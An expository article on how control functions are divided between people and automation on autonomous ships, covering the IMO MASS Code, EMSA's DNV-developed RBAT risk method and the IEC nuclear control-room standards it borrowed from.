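# How control functions are divided between people and automation on autonomous ships

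## Autonomous ships and the question of who does what

An autonomous ship is one on which software or people on shore do some of the work that a crew used to do on board. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls these ships maritime autonomous surface ships, or MASS. The definition in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026, covers any ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". This includes a cargo ship that navigates itself along a coast with no one on board, as well as a ship with officers on the bridge and software in charge of a single job.

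On a conventional ship, the crew divides the work by custom. Officers on the bridge keep a lookout, decide on course and speed, and see to the steering; engineers look after the machinery; deckhands handle the mooring lines. IMO wrote its older safety rules assuming that at least a minimum crew would be on board to do this work. That assumption no longer holds when some of the work goes to computers and some to people on land. Before an authority can approve such a ship, somebody has to write down what the ship must do, divide it into tasks, and assign each task to a human or a machine. Much of the method European authorities now use for this comes from the design of control rooms in nuclear power plants.

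### The parts of the system

An autonomous ship has the familiar hull, engines or batteries, and rudders or thrusters. Its automation usually consists of several systems with different jobs. *RBAT Method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a situation awareness system gathers information about the ship's surroundings from radar, cameras, lidar, satellite positioning, electronic charts and the radio signals ships send to identify themselves. A separate autonomous navigation system sends manoeuvring commands, and a propulsion and motion control system turns them into thrust. The systems should be separated so that an error in one cannot spread to the next through shared memory or processing time. Before the owner has chosen suppliers, this separation may be only an assumption.

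Some autonomous ships have a full crew, some have a few people for particular jobs, and some sail with no one aboard.

A remote operation centre (ROC) is a place away from the ship from which people monitor or control it, over a communication link that can fail. One operator may look after several ships, and much of the commercial case for autonomous ships depends on this. For EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021), DNV interviewed twelve people from industry, research and its own staff. DNV is a classification society, a private body that sets technical rules for ships and inspects ships against them. The interviewees thought several types of project would be profitable only if the fleet could grow faster than the number of centres and operators.

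The last part is the concept of operations (ConOps), a document that describes how the owner plans to use, man and supervise the ship and its remote centre. Kvinnesland and colleagues expect it to cover the waters and weather the ship will meet, the surrounding infrastructure, the manning of every part of the voyage, and the arrangements for supervising a fleet when one or more of its ships are in trouble. The ConOps is the first place to look for who does what, but it often gives only part of the answer.

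### A cargo ship enters port

DNV devised three fictional ships to try out its method. One is an 80-metre battery-powered cargo ship with nobody on board, part of a fleet of three sister vessels. A vessel operator and a chief engineer work in the remote centre, and there is also a dock operator. As the ship arrives in port through moderately busy water, it has to observe its surroundings, avoid collision and grounding, steer, control its speed, and finally put out a mooring line and secure it to the quay.

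Anyone would call this an autonomous ship. But who is watching for other vessels, who decides where to go, and who steers?

In EMSA's *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020), DNV worked through a harbour approach in which the division of work between people and automation changes from task to task. The navigation system detects other vessels without human involvement. It also calculates the arrival time, but only after a remote operator has loaded the port's traffic regulations into it. When the system generates possible routes, the remote operator supervises, responds to alarms and monitors whether the ship follows its route. Kvinnesland and colleagues give their own example of slowing the ship, in which the propulsion and motion control system adjusts the speed on commands from the navigation system, with a joystick in the remote centre as a backup.

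The owner could also have had the remote operator steer the ship all the way in by joystick, using camera images. The ship would still be empty and would look the same from the quay, but a person would be watching, deciding and steering throughout. Or the software might propose a route and wait for the operator to accept it. A harbour master who wants to know whom to call, or an investigator after a collision, needs to know which arrangement was in force, and the term "autonomous ship" does not specify it.

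Of DNV's other two test ships, one is a 15-metre ferry that carries passengers but no crew. A single vessel operator ashore supervises it passively as part of a fleet of ten, which means being available to step in when the system raises an alert. The other, a 120-metre car and passenger ferry, keeps its bridge and deck crew and moves only the chief engineer to land.

Ocean Infinity operates uncrewed vessels for coastal surveillance in the Middle East from a control centre on shore. Carsten Haagensen, an executive at the company, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (2026) that control there is "redistributed, not removed", with operators monitoring several vessels at once and intervening when they have to. Ocean Infinity sells this service, so the article is not a neutral source on how well the arrangement works, but its description of where people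 now work fits DNV's examples.

### Function, allocation, automation, autonomy

To say precisely who does what, one has to describe the work without assuming who does it. DNV does this with the term "function", which it took from the nuclear standards and defines as a purpose that someone or something has to accomplish, stated without naming the physical means. "Avoid collision" is a function, but "look out of the bridge window" is not, because it presupposes a bridge, a window and a pair of eyes. A designer who starts from the second description will ask how to imitate a lookout, whereas the first leaves room for radar, for a camera and a remote operator, or for some mixture. The neutral description also gives an authority a fixed basis for comparing a crewed ship with an uncrewed one, since both have to avoid collisions.

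DNV was not perfectly consistent about this. Its sources used the word "task" in conflicting ways, so elsewhere in EMSA's 2020 report it settled on the slogan "Humans perform tasks. Systems perform functions." Taken literally, this would assign every function to a machine before anyone had considered who should perform it. A reading that fits the rest of the method is that a function is unassigned until someone allocates it, and "task" means the share allocated to people.

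Allocation, which the nuclear standards call assignment, is the distribution of functions between people and automation. DNV came to consider a two-way split between human and machine too coarse, so it asked users of its method to also record which person or system is involved, where that person is, and what kind of role they play. Its tables therefore carry labels such as "RO1" for the first remote operator and "LO1" for the first local one. These labels help designers find workload problems on paper, such as the same remote operator being assigned a dozen tasks during the same few minutes of a harbour approach.

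DNV took its definition of automation from the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who in 1997 defined it as "the execution by a machine agent (usually a computer) of a function" that a human previously carried out. Whether something counts as automation therefore depends on who used to do it, so the baseline for a ship is the crew of a conventional ship. An autopilot that holds a heading qualifies because a helmsman used to do that, and so does software that plots a course around other traffic. In the 2025 version of the method, Kvinnesland and colleagues changed "machine agent" to "software agent", which fits the computer systems they have in mind but, read strictly, would exclude a purely mechanical device.

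DNV, citing later work by Thomas Sheridan and Parasuraman, pointed out that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them. It warned against reading the definition as a direct swap of person for machine, which the wording can suggest. The remote operator who loads traffic regulations and answers alarms, for example, does work that had no exact counterpart on the old bridge.

Autonomy is harder to define. DNV described it as "technology operates alone", mainly to explain why it avoided the word. It expected most of the technology it would assess to be a further step in automation, with people still involved, and it could not find a clear line between autonomy and advanced automation. Most importantly, DNV wanted to find the risks that arise when people and machines do a job together, and a vocabulary built around technology operating alone would have excluded many of them.

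DNV cited a 1999 proposal by Krogmann in which automation follows programmed logic, while autonomy uses computational intelligence to adapt to situations that nobody anticipated. DNV did not deny that future systems might differ in this way, but it put the emphasis elsewhere. The difference matters a good deal to someone who has to test a ship's software, and the broad word "automation" hides it by covering both kinds of system. It matters less for the narrower job of saying who does what, because a function needs a responsible person or system in either case.

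The expectation of gradual change has held up so far. Michael Kei, a vice president at the American classification society ABS, writes in *MASS Momentum* (2026) that attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones, and that autonomy still relies on people, on board or ashore. IMO kept the word "autonomous" but applies it to processes and equipment that determine what to do without human intervention under specified conditions, so one ship can have autonomous and non-autonomous parts. Classification societies have tried to sort ships or functions into numbered levels of autonomy. DNV's method does not use such a scale, though it draws on several principles from the research on levels.

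### How a control-room method reached shipping

In 2020, no specific rules existed for autonomous ships. An owner who wanted to build one had to use what regulators call the alternative design approach, and argue that an unconventional ship would be safe enough without meeting the ordinary rules to the letter. The flag state, the country in which the owner registers the ship, judges that argument. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), the European Union's technical agency for safety at sea, explains on its project page that each flag state might interpret the approach differently, which would lead to different levels of safety. EMSA therefore hired DNV, then called DNV GL, to develop a Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) in a project that ran from August 2020 to December 2024.

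DNV began by reading what other industries had done. Its first report, dated 18 December 2020, covers guidelines from five classification societies, including DNV's own, and a European research project on autonomous ships. It also covers standards and reports from outside shipping, on nuclear power, civil aviation and defence, and a general standard for control centres. DNV left out the car industry because it considered a car smaller and in some ways simpler than a ship and its supporting infrastructure. Aircraft seemed more comparable to ships, as did industries that have long used central or remote control rooms.

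The nuclear industry had such a tradition and had written the method down. Two standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out how to derive the work of a plant's operators from the plant's purposes, and DNV took most of its core definitions from them. Unlike a power plant, which changes its operating state but stays in place, a ship has to get somewhere, so DNV borrowed the word "mission" from aviation and defence to describe what a ship is for. DNV took its list of verbs for describing pieces of work from a 1991 NASA report on commercial aircraft.

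The review found that using a hierarchy of functions to divide work between people and machines was accepted practice in nuclear power and aviation. That is a fair reason to try the method on ships, though it is not evidence that the method makes ships safer. To test it, DNV identified 47 projects connected with autonomous vessels, agreed on the three fictional ships with EMSA and flag state representatives, and later used the method on real projects as well. Such trials can show whether a method is workable and reveals hazards, but it would take years of operation to show whether the ships that pass are safer.

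The procedure had 15 steps in May 2021, then 20, then 21, and finally 19, according to *RBAT Part 3 Method development* (Hoem and Kvinnesland, 2025). Every version had the same five parts: describe the use of automation, analyse the hazards, analyse the safeguards, evaluate the risk, and address it. The first part includes the allocation of functions, and the later parts depend on getting it right. The method description reached revision 4.2 on 24 April 2025.

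By then the European Union had also tried to extend the use of RBAT beyond Europe. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session of the International Maritime Organization's Maritime Safety Committee*, a draft prepared for a meeting in the early summer of 2023, proposes it as a risk assessment method for the code that IMO was then writing. IMO's definition of an agent, a human or software responsible for performing or supervising control actions, matches DNV's almost word for word, though the match alone does not show who borrowed from whom.

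Kvinnesland and colleagues state that the purpose of RBAT is to find out whether a ship that relies more on software, or on operators ashore, is at least as safe as a conventional one. The standard procedure does not compare accident rates. Experts consulted during the project concluded that nobody can put a sensible probability on a programming error that is present from the start and stays hidden until particular circumstances trigger it. Analysts instead assess how bad the worst credible outcome would be, how often the ship is exposed to the conditions for it, and how good the safeguards are. This makes the list of who does what more important, because a safeguard that relies on an operator is worth little if nobody has established that the operator will be there and free to act.

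Hoem and Kvinnesland name maritime authorities, shipping companies and system developers as the intended users of the web-based tool, and any of them can ask an EU member state or EMSA for access. A developer can use it at the design stage to find out what the ship needs, and an authority can use it to review a developer's assessment. When EMSA commissioned the work, it had in mind an authority deciding whether to approve a preliminary design for an autonomous ship.

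Both kinds of user are supposed to start from the ConOps, but it may not list the functions or who performs them. Hoem and Kvinnesland then have the user draw these up at the start of the risk assessment. An owner can therefore come to an authority with a ship, a remote centre and a ConOps, and only then discover that nobody has decided who will watch for other vessels on the way into port.

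## Functional analysis in the IEC control-room standards

Designers who follow the nuclear standards should not end up in that position, because they have to list the functions before they lay out the control room. IEC has required this since 1989, when it first published IEC 60964, its general standard for main control rooms. A supplement, IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2000), known as IEC 61839, set out the detailed procedure. IEC's catalogue lists it as a first edition with a stability date of 2025, meaning that the responsible committee planned to leave the text unchanged until then. CENELEC, Europe's electrotechnical standards body, adopted it without modification as *Nuclear power plants* (2014).

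IEC sells the standard, and the free preview stops partway through the clause on functional analysis. For the clause on assignment, the public can therefore read only a list of headings, a short overview and some summaries by outsiders.

### Starting from the purpose of the plant

The procedure has two steps, functional analysis and assignment. Analysis begins with the two operational goals IEC gives for the plant: a safety goal, to prevent the release of radioactivity, and an availability goal, to generate electricity in a controlled way. Designers divide these into subgoals and then identify all the functions the plant needs to achieve them. This produces a hierarchy, with goals at the top, the functions of whole systems in the middle and control functions at the bottom. A control function is the piece of work later assigned to a person or a machine.

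Functions can be divided almost indefinitely, so IEC has designers write their own rules for when to stop. A branch typically ends when what remains is purely mechanical and needs no control, or when it reaches a single parameter or actuator, such as one valve. The functions at the bottom must also form a complete set. This is demanding because nobody will assign a missing function to people or automation, and the public text offers no test for completeness beyond the designers' own rules and some iteration.

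Safety and availability goals often break down into the same functions, so the IEC lets designers treat the two goals together. It also acknowledges that a strict hierarchy is not the only way to represent a plant. For a new plant, designers should break down the mechanical, electrical and other systems together, early in the overall plant design, so that they don't have to redo the control room later.

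Once designers have a static list of control functions, they work out what information each one needs. The details here come from the French text, which runs a page further than the English in the preview. Designers identify the parameters that show the state of the plant, the actions and equipment involved, the reference values for checking that the function has worked, and the function's importance for safety. They also record how someone could tell that the function is working correctly, what could replace it if it fails, and how to choose among the replacements. IEC's example is a plant with several redundant circuits for removing heat, where the right choice depends on the condition of the plant. The record also includes support functions, such as the supply of air or electricity.

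Designers analyse timing last. They choose a sufficient number of events and plant conditions, covering normal operation, abnormal operation and accidents, and examine the functions that each event requires as a group. An operator who would have ten minutes for one function alone may have far less if an accident requires five others at the same time. A remote operator with a dozen tasks in the same few minutes of a harbour approach has this problem, and a list of functions without times would not reveal it.

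### Where a function can go

IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2018), the third edition of IEC 60964, defines functional analysis as the examination of a system's functional goals "with respect to available manpower, technology, and other resources", as a basis for deciding how to assign and carry out each function. DNV took the same definition from the 2009 edition.

Manpower, technology and other resources are what designers have to work with when they examine a goal, rather than three places where a function might go. Other resources might include money, time, a standby generator or a tug in the harbour. Any of these can change which arrangements are feasible, but none of them receives a control function. For example, a tug makes it easier to berth a ship, but a person or software still has to decide when to call for one.

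IEC 61839 defines assignment as a distribution of functions among "the human and automated constituents of a system". If a function is assigned to humans, the control-room staff achieve it by manual control, monitoring, "high-level mental processing" or some combination of these. If it is assigned to a machine, automation achieves it.

The word "machine" is misleading here because a control room contains many machines that don't automate anything. IEC notes that staff need displays and manual controls to carry out their functions, and that this hardware is part of the instrumentation and control system. A joystick would be listed as a machine in an inventory of equipment, but steering with it is a human function, even when the operator is ashore and no one is aboard the ship.

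The English text counts monitoring as human work, while the French lists only manual control, intellectual work and combinations of the two. The difference hardly matters in a nuclear control room, where the same people do all of this work. On an autonomous ship, however, a remote operator may only monitor for hours, and someone has to decide whether that counts as holding a function. DNV later addressed this by making supervision a separate role.

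*Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology* (Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues, 2022) reports that IEC 61839 uses four categories from a 1992 document of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA): functions that designers must automate, functions that automation serves better, functions that designers should give to people, and functions that people and automation should share. The IAEA's later safety guide SSG-51 distinguishes several forms of sharing. Automation may carry out some aspects of a function while people do the rest, take control only once people have given permission, or run the function by itself except in predefined circumstances that call for manual control.

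American review guidance also allows a combination of personnel and automation, according to *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025). All of these arrangements divide the work between the same two kinds of agent, people and automation, either by part of the work or by circumstance. A designer who writes only "shared" has not yet specified who does which part, or when.

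### Criteria before choices

Before assigning functions to people or machines, designers characterise them. They group functions where that helps, define every action needed to accomplish them, and identify measurable characteristics they can compare with what people and machines can do. Kovesdi and colleagues call this stage task analysis, which is a little confusing because "task" in IEC 61839 refers only to what people do, and no function has been assigned to people yet.

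The designers then assign functions to people or automation using criteria they fixed beforehand. A team that chose its criteria after seeing a supplier's product could justify nearly any division of work, and an authority could not tell.

IEC's headings list three sources of criteria for assigning functions to people or machines. One is a comparison of human and machine capabilities, a practice that goes back to Paul Fitts's much-criticised list of 1951. Another is law, including national and international rules and guides. The third is the policies of the plant's operating utility and vendors. The section on capabilities takes up about two pages of the English text. The sections on law and policy start on the same page as the one on the assignment process, so IEC cannot have written much about either.

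The headings do not show which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An older procedure, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983 and described by Kovesdi and colleagues, offers one answer. Designers first determine whether law, regulation or technical feasibility makes a particular assignment mandatory. They then split the function into sensing, thinking and moving, and judge how well people and automation would do each. If one would perform excellently and the other poorly, the function must go to the better performer. If both would do well, it goes to whichever has a slight advantage, and if both fall in the middle of the scale, either will do. If both are unacceptable, the designers presumably have to change the function or the way the plant operates.

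IEC's scheme accepts company policy as a basis for assigning a function to people or automation, but it is the most awkward basis for an authority to deal with. For example, an owner who can make money only if one person looks after ten ferries has a commercial reason to automate. When policy determines the assignment, the record should show this, because a reviewer may otherwise mistake a business decision for an engineering finding.

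IEC assigns all this work to a team called "the designer". The team's expertise should generally cover nuclear and non-nuclear systems engineering, systems analysis, instrumentation and control, information and computer systems, human factors engineering, plant operation, and the writing of normal and emergency procedures. A ship's team would need naval architects and marine engineers instead of nuclear engineers, and people who have stood watch at sea or in a remote centre instead of plant operators. Experienced remote operators may be hard to find for a new type of ship.

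Designers test the finished assignment of functions using IEC 61771, which sets out procedures for verifying and validating both the assignment and the complete control-room system (IEC, 1995). IEC 61839 does not cover this testing.

### What the 2018 edition changed

The 2018 edition of IEC 60964 defines "task" as an action by a person, whereas the previous edition also included actions by machines. IEC 61839 had already adopted the narrower meaning in 2000, stating in a footnote that this departed from IEC 60964. The 2018 change therefore brought IEC 60964, the general standard, into line with both IEC 61839 and DNV's usage for ships, which DNV had taken from IEC 61839.

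IEC also clarified the meaning of task analysis and updated the links to related standards and IAEA guidance. It clarified how robust the main control room's support services must be for staff to keep using the room during a severe accident or an extreme external hazard. This is meant to keep people at their posts as conditions get worse, which is the opposite of the aim behind an uncrewed ship.

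While the 2009 edition was still current, an IEC technical report found that IEC 60964 mixed control-room design with human factors engineering and treated human factors incompletely. The 2018 edition did not separate the two subjects. IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2024), numbered IEC 63351, is a separate human factors standard with its own clause on functional analysis and assignment. The free preview again shows only the clause's headings, one of which covers the re-evaluation of an assignment. IEC plans to limit a future edition of IEC 60964 to control-room design. The 2024 standard still lists IEC 61839 among its required references, so the procedure from 2000 remains in use. A ship designer looking for current nuclear practice would do well to read IEC 61839 and IEC 63351 together.

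### Events nobody anticipated

According to a note to IEC 61839, the design of a plant and the resulting analysis of functions and tasks cover only anticipated events, scenarios and combinations of failures. Unforeseen situations may also need diagnosis and handling, but this is "obviously to be handled by the operating staff" and therefore outside the standard.

No method can list events that nobody has thought of, so the limit is not a defect. The problem is the word "obviously", because dealing with the unforeseen is also a function, possibly the hardest one in the plant, and IEC assigns it to people without analysing it or applying any criteria. This is reasonable in a nuclear plant, where staff who know the plant are on shift in the control room and local operators can go and look at the equipment.

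The IAEA's SSG-51 goes somewhat further. It counts improvisation, flexibility and judgement among human strengths. It asks designers to consider whether the displays and controls can support a response to an unexpected event, whether extra tools are available, and whether staff could use equipment for something other than its intended purpose, such as using the fire protection system to remove heat.

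Suppose instead that a cable begins to overheat behind a panel on DNV's uncrewed cargo ship, where nobody thought to put a sensor. If the ship had an engineer on board, they might smell it during a round, open the panel and isolate the cable. The operator in the remote centre has only the sensor readings and remote commands that the designers provided for events they anticipated. If the link to the centre also fails, the ship has no operating staff.

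IEC's note therefore assumes that somebody is available, can find out what is happening, has the means to act, and has enough time. A crew stationed in a control room meets the first condition by definition and has a fair chance of meeting the rest. The owner of an autonomous ship has to demonstrate all four, possibly for several ships at once.

DNV dealt with part of the problem in its 2018 guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships, which it summarised in its 2020 report for EMSA. Under the guideline, designers should describe what a function does if expected human input does not arrive, for instance because communication with the remote centre has failed. A time-out should normally keep the function from hanging, and after a failure the function should end in a predictable, controllable safe state. People who have to take over should first get ample time to understand the situation.

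These rules improve on IEC's note by treating the absence of a person as an anticipated event, but they do not supply the missing diagnosis. Stopping and holding position may keep a ship safe even if no one knows what is wrong, but it does little about a fire and could make matters worse in a narrow channel.

Another possibility is software that copes with situations its programmers did not foresee, which is roughly what Krogmann meant by autonomy. If it worked, IEC could no longer take for granted that people should handle such situations. The authority would then need evidence of how the software behaves in events that nobody can list, and tests based on anticipated events can provide only some of it. With or without such software, the ConOps should name who or what handles unforeseen situations, because nobody does so by default on a ship with no one aboard.

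### What carries over to a ship

DNV reads "plant" in the IEC definitions as the ship together with its remote centre, if it has one. Much of the analysis still applies, because ships, like plants, have a safety goal and a commercial one, and their designers can state the functions before choosing who performs them. IEC's questions about each function are particularly useful for the communication link. The link is a support function, like a plant's electricity supply, and answering the questions properly means noting which other functions stop when the link stops.

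IEC also tells designers who are altering an existing control room to take particular care to identify the areas that the change affects indirectly. On DNV's car ferry, moving the chief engineer ashore directly changes the supervision of the machinery. If that engineer also used to help fight fires or evacuate passengers, the ferry loses that help too, and a designer who looked only at the engine controls would miss this.

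Shipping should not expect the procedure to come with much tested experience. The weaknesses that Kovesdi and colleagues identify in existing nuclear guidance include its focus on blank-slate designs, the small number of real-world cases in the United States, and the lack of explicit attention to teamwork. The last of these matters for shipping because a remote centre that looks after a fleet depends heavily on teamwork.

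The IAEA applies SSG-51 primarily to land-based, stationary plants, where designers can define normal, abnormal and accident conditions mostly by the state of the plant. But a ship in perfect working order can be in no danger in open water and in serious difficulty an hour later, in fog outside a port. Its designers therefore have to vary the place and the weather as well as the faults when they choose representative events, and it is harder for them to know when they have chosen enough events.

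Designers also cannot assume a permanent control-room crew. The IEC defines control-room staff as personnel stationed in the control room, and it excludes normally unattended control points from the scope of IEC 60964. An empty bridge resembles one of these unattended points. The remote centre is a better counterpart to the main control room, but only if the people in it are free to attend to the ship. If one operator supervises ten ferries, designers have to check the time requirements across the whole fleet, because two ferries may need help at once.

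Nuclear plants also have a backup for the main control room. If staff can no longer perform the safety functions there, they can use a supplementary control room or, at some older plants, panels elsewhere on the site. A ship with nobody on board has no similar backup unless the owner provides a second remote centre or automation that can control the ship without human help.

Other traffic is probably the largest gap in applying the IEC standards to ships. A nuclear plant faces outside hazards, but it does not share its space with other operators who manoeuvre in response to what it does. At sea, an officer on another ship guesses what the autonomous ship is about to do and manoeuvres accordingly, sometimes wrongly. The time available to avoid a collision depends on both ships, so designers cannot calculate it from their own ship's speed and turning circle alone. They also need a function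 for making the ship's intentions clear to everyone else on the water, which IEC's two goals for a power plant do not cover.

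## From a ship's mission to its control functions

When DNV adapted the IEC procedure, it put a description of the ship's journey above the functions because a ship, unlike a power plant, has to reach a destination.

The hierarchy in DNV's 2020 framework for EMSA has three levels. The top level is the mission model, which contains the operational goals. These are the ship's overall purpose, the phases of its work and the operations within each phase. The next level is the function tree, which contains the functional goals, meaning the performance each function must deliver for the level above to succeed. The bottom level contains the control functions and the control actions that make them up. Designers allocate work to people or software at this level.

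### From the cargo to the thrusters

Kvinnesland and colleagues follow one branch of the hierarchy through much of their method description:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Mission | Carry cargo between two ports safely and on schedule |
| Mission phase | Port arrival |
| Operation | Dock the ship |
| Control function | Perform manoeuvring |
| Control function, one level down | Provide acceleration or deceleration |
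| Control action | Adjust speed |

A designer moves down the branch by asking "how". The ship docks partly by manoeuvring, manoeuvres partly by speeding up and slowing down, and changes speed by changing the thrust of its azimuth thrusters, which are propeller units that can turn to push in any direction. The designer moves back up by asking "why". The ship slows down in order to manoeuvre, and manoeuvres in order to dock. DNV GL had already used these two questions in SAFEMASS, an earlier study of autonomous ships.

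If nobody can say why a function is in the tree, it probably doesn't belong there. Asking how a function is achieved is a weaker check, because a designer can answer with a list that leaves something out.

The two questions also work less well at the upper levels. Slowing down is a means of docking, but arriving in port is a stretch of the journey rather than a means of transporting cargo. DNV starts a new phase when the ship's surroundings change recognisably or an operation begins or ends. The upper levels therefore divide the work by time and place, and the lower levels by purpose. Designers need both because they may give the same function to different agents in different phases. For example, software might adjust the speed without human help on the open sea, while a remote operator does it in port.

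Besides arrival, port activities, departure and transit, the mission model has a phase for inspection, maintenance and repair and another for emergencies. Although emergencies such as a fire or a lost communication link are unplanned, DNV counts a successful response as an operational goal, so designers have to allocate that work too. Users add their own phase for special work at sea, such as a heavy lift.

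DNV tried joining the mission model and the function tree into a single diagram, but it was far too large because the same functions appeared under many different operations. Docking, for instance, also requires ballasting, watertight integrity and security. DNV instead kept a separate list of 26 top-level functions, from navigation to medical response, and used a matrix to mark which functions each operation needs. The whole hierarchy is therefore not strictly a tree, since one function can have several parents.

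DNV also uses the presence of several parents to tell top-level functions from operations, which can look very similar. Maintaining stability is a function because the ship needs it both when loading cargo and when dealing with flooding. However, DNV classes harbour manoeuvring as an operation in its mission model and as a control function in its example of allocation. This inconsistency does little harm as long as the designers notice it and neither analyse harbour manoeuvring twice nor assume that someone else has covered it.

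Kvinnesland and colleagues offer the generic tree as a starting point and treat its lower levels as suggestions. Users reword them, add what is missing and write a short description of how their ship performs each function. They should also include functions that only support others, and consider functions that depend on equipment outside the ship, such as navigational aids.

### Where to stop

In 2020, DNV divided functions only until it could describe the human actions needed to achieve a functional goal. It worried that a more detailed function tree would start to resemble an actual design and no longer suit ships in general. Under the more precise 2025 rule, users keep dividing functions until only one agent, a person or a software system, is responsible for each control action in normal operation.

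If software controls a ship's speed while an operator ashore steers, "perform manoeuvring" is too broad because it has two agents, whereas "adjust speed" and "adjust heading" have one each. In the example by Kvinnesland and colleagues, the performing agent for "adjust speed" is the propulsion and motion control system. A separate column lists the other systems that must work for the action to succeed, including the navigation system and the power supply. Another column is for other people who must act, and is meant to show whether the ship needs anyone. In the example, it mistakenly lists a piece of equipment, "Backup system w/Joystick in ROC", instead of the operator who would use the joystick.

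If dividing a function further would give too much detail, users name the agent that makes the decision. The agent they name can therefore depend on how far they divide the function. For example, the navigation system decides how fast the ship should go, and the propulsion system carries out the decision. An analyst who treats these as one function will name only the navigation system, while one who separates them will name both systems. Both records are correct, but a reviewer has to know which level each one describes.

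Under this rule, designers cannot tell how far to divide a function until they have some idea of who will do the work, even though they are supposed to describe functions without assuming who performs them. A branch can stop early if one deckhand does the job alone, but it needs several more levels if three software systems and a remote operator share the job. A crewed ship and an uncrewed one with the same mission will therefore have trees of different depths, and an authority can compare the trees only at a level they share. Designers will probably have to go back and forth between the tree and a draft allocation.

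### How depth changes the assessed risk

Where analysts stop dividing a function into smaller ones affects the risk assessment as well as the paperwork. Kvinnesland and colleagues warn that a function analysed at a high level takes on the risk rating of its most critical part. Suppose analysts consider failure to adjust the heading a high risk and failure to adjust the speed a medium risk. If they assess only "perform manoeuvring", they rate the whole function high. Assessing the two actions separately would lower the rating for speed adjustment to medium, without any change to the ship.

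The broad assessment is cautious, but it doesn't show the owner what to fix. Kvinnesland and colleagues suggest a closer analysis in such cases, using RBAT or another technique such as failure mode and effects analysis, which examines the ways each part can fail.

A closer analysis can also lower the rating by revealing several independent supervisors within what had looked like a single function. The lower rating is justified if the supervisors really are independent. But an owner has an incentive to keep dividing a function that is rated high risk, and no incentive to continue once the rating is acceptable, so a reviewer should ask why each branch stops where it does.

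Dividing functions in more detail also makes the analysis longer. RBAT has eight guidewords for ways a control action can go wrong, such as "not provided" or "stops too soon", and six categories of cause, which gives 48 combinations for each function. Ten functions would produce 480, and dividing each of them into three would produce 1,440, without counting the different phases of the mission. Kvinnesland and colleagues let analysts treat equivalent cases together and set aside those that don't affect safety. Analysts also don't have to examine every function in every phase. They first identify a general failure, such as the ship not slowing down, and then look for the phase where it would do the most harm, such as when the ship is close to a quay. The same failure may not matter much on the open ocean.

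### Other ways of breaking down a ship

DNV took part of its mission model from AUTOSHIP, a research project funded by the European Union. According to DNV's account for EMSA, AUTOSHIP groups functions under broad operations, such as administration, fleet management, technical services and work along the coast, in port and on inland waterways, and then divides the functions into tasks and sub-tasks. AUTOSHIP's phases also include hinterland activities and mission planning, which DNV left out because they concerned logistics more than how people and automation work together. Some planning had to stay in, however. One of the failures that Kvinnesland and colleagues analyse is a ship that runs aground because it has no valid voyage plan.

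AUTOSHIP gives its functions and tasks codes so that designers can use the same reference for a piece of information across tools and stages of development. According to a summary by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, one of the project's aims is to reduce discrepancies between design descriptions and actual designs. The AUTOSHIP breakdown therefore serves to organise information throughout the design process, whereas DNV built its own breakdown for allocation and risk assessment. A shipbuilder could reasonably use both, as long as everyone involved understands that an AUTOSHIP "task" is not necessarily something a person does.

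In *JIP Autonomous Shipping*, the Dutch research organisation TNO took a 2001 breakdown of work on bulk carriers and asked what would happen to each part if the deck crew left (van den Broek, 2019). The breakdown uses hierarchical task analysis, a long-established method that divides goals into smaller goals and then into individual actions. The three main goals in the breakdown are to provide transportation, conduct port operations and plan the ship's life cycle.

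The result is very detailed where officers use their judgement. Nine levels down, under collision avoidance, one entry is working out another vessel's intentions by communicating with it. The neighbouring entries are checking its behaviour and drawing on existing knowledge. The officer also has to make the ship's own intentions clear, by radio, by whistle or by how the ship presents itself to the other vessel.

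Leaving port takes twelve steps, several of which involve pilots, tugs, linesmen or the traffic service. Van den Broek points out that uncrewed ships will still have to deal with them. If the traffic service calls an uncrewed ship, either its automation has to interpret speech or a remote operator has to relay the instruction, which takes longer.

However, a breakdown that starts from the crew can lose functions when the crew is removed. Van den Broek considers "anticipate emergency" redundant on a ship with nobody aboard. This is correct for the function as defined in this breakdown, where it consists only of preparing, conducting and ending drills. But the ship can still catch fire or lose power, and a designer who deleted the function might not notice that nothing else in the breakdown dealt with emergencies. DNV's mission model lists both fire and loss of power as operations, whether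 or not there is a crew.

*Towards Unmanned cargo ships*, Kooij's dissertation from Delft University of Technology, breaks down functions and tasks separately. A container ship's main functions include floating, moving, performing its mission and communicating, none of which depends on having a crew. Separating the two breakdowns keeps the detail about what people do without using it to determine what the ship needs.

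No standard that DNV reviewed had fixed rules for dividing functions into levels, so an authority has little reason to insist on one template. It is more useful to check whether the breakdown covers everything the ship has to do, including undocumented tasks the old crew did.

### Functions that don't fit

DNV found several functions that have no natural place in a tree. Communication is the clearest case, because it serves many goals at once. A radio message may bring information, such as a distress signal, or exert control, as when one ship tells another to give way. DNV says that designers must first establish who is communicating what, and why. It nevertheless made communication a top-level function, while TNO spread it across the activities it serves. Designers can more easily see what a failed link would take away in DNV's arrangement, and what each message is for in TNO's. On a conventional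 ship, the crew connects the radio link to its purposes by listening and acting on what they hear. An uncrewed ship has no crew aboard to do this, so its designers need both views.

Steering and propulsion carry out decisions made during navigation, and DNV accepts that they could be classed under it. But it places them under manoeuvring, a separate top-level function. TNO's breakdown also puts the control of heading and speed alongside navigation. This separation is useful in practice because following a bad route accurately is a different problem from being unable to turn. Taking over with a joystick can correct a bad route only if somebody has noticed that the route is bad.

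DNV made integrated monitoring and control a top-level function because operators at the remote centre may lose all monitoring at once if the centre loses power. It did so even though monitoring is logically part of each function being monitored, as monitoring thrust is part of thrust control. DNV also made auxiliary functions a top-level group. Lubrication, for example, logically belongs under propulsion, but its importance is easier to see in a separate group.

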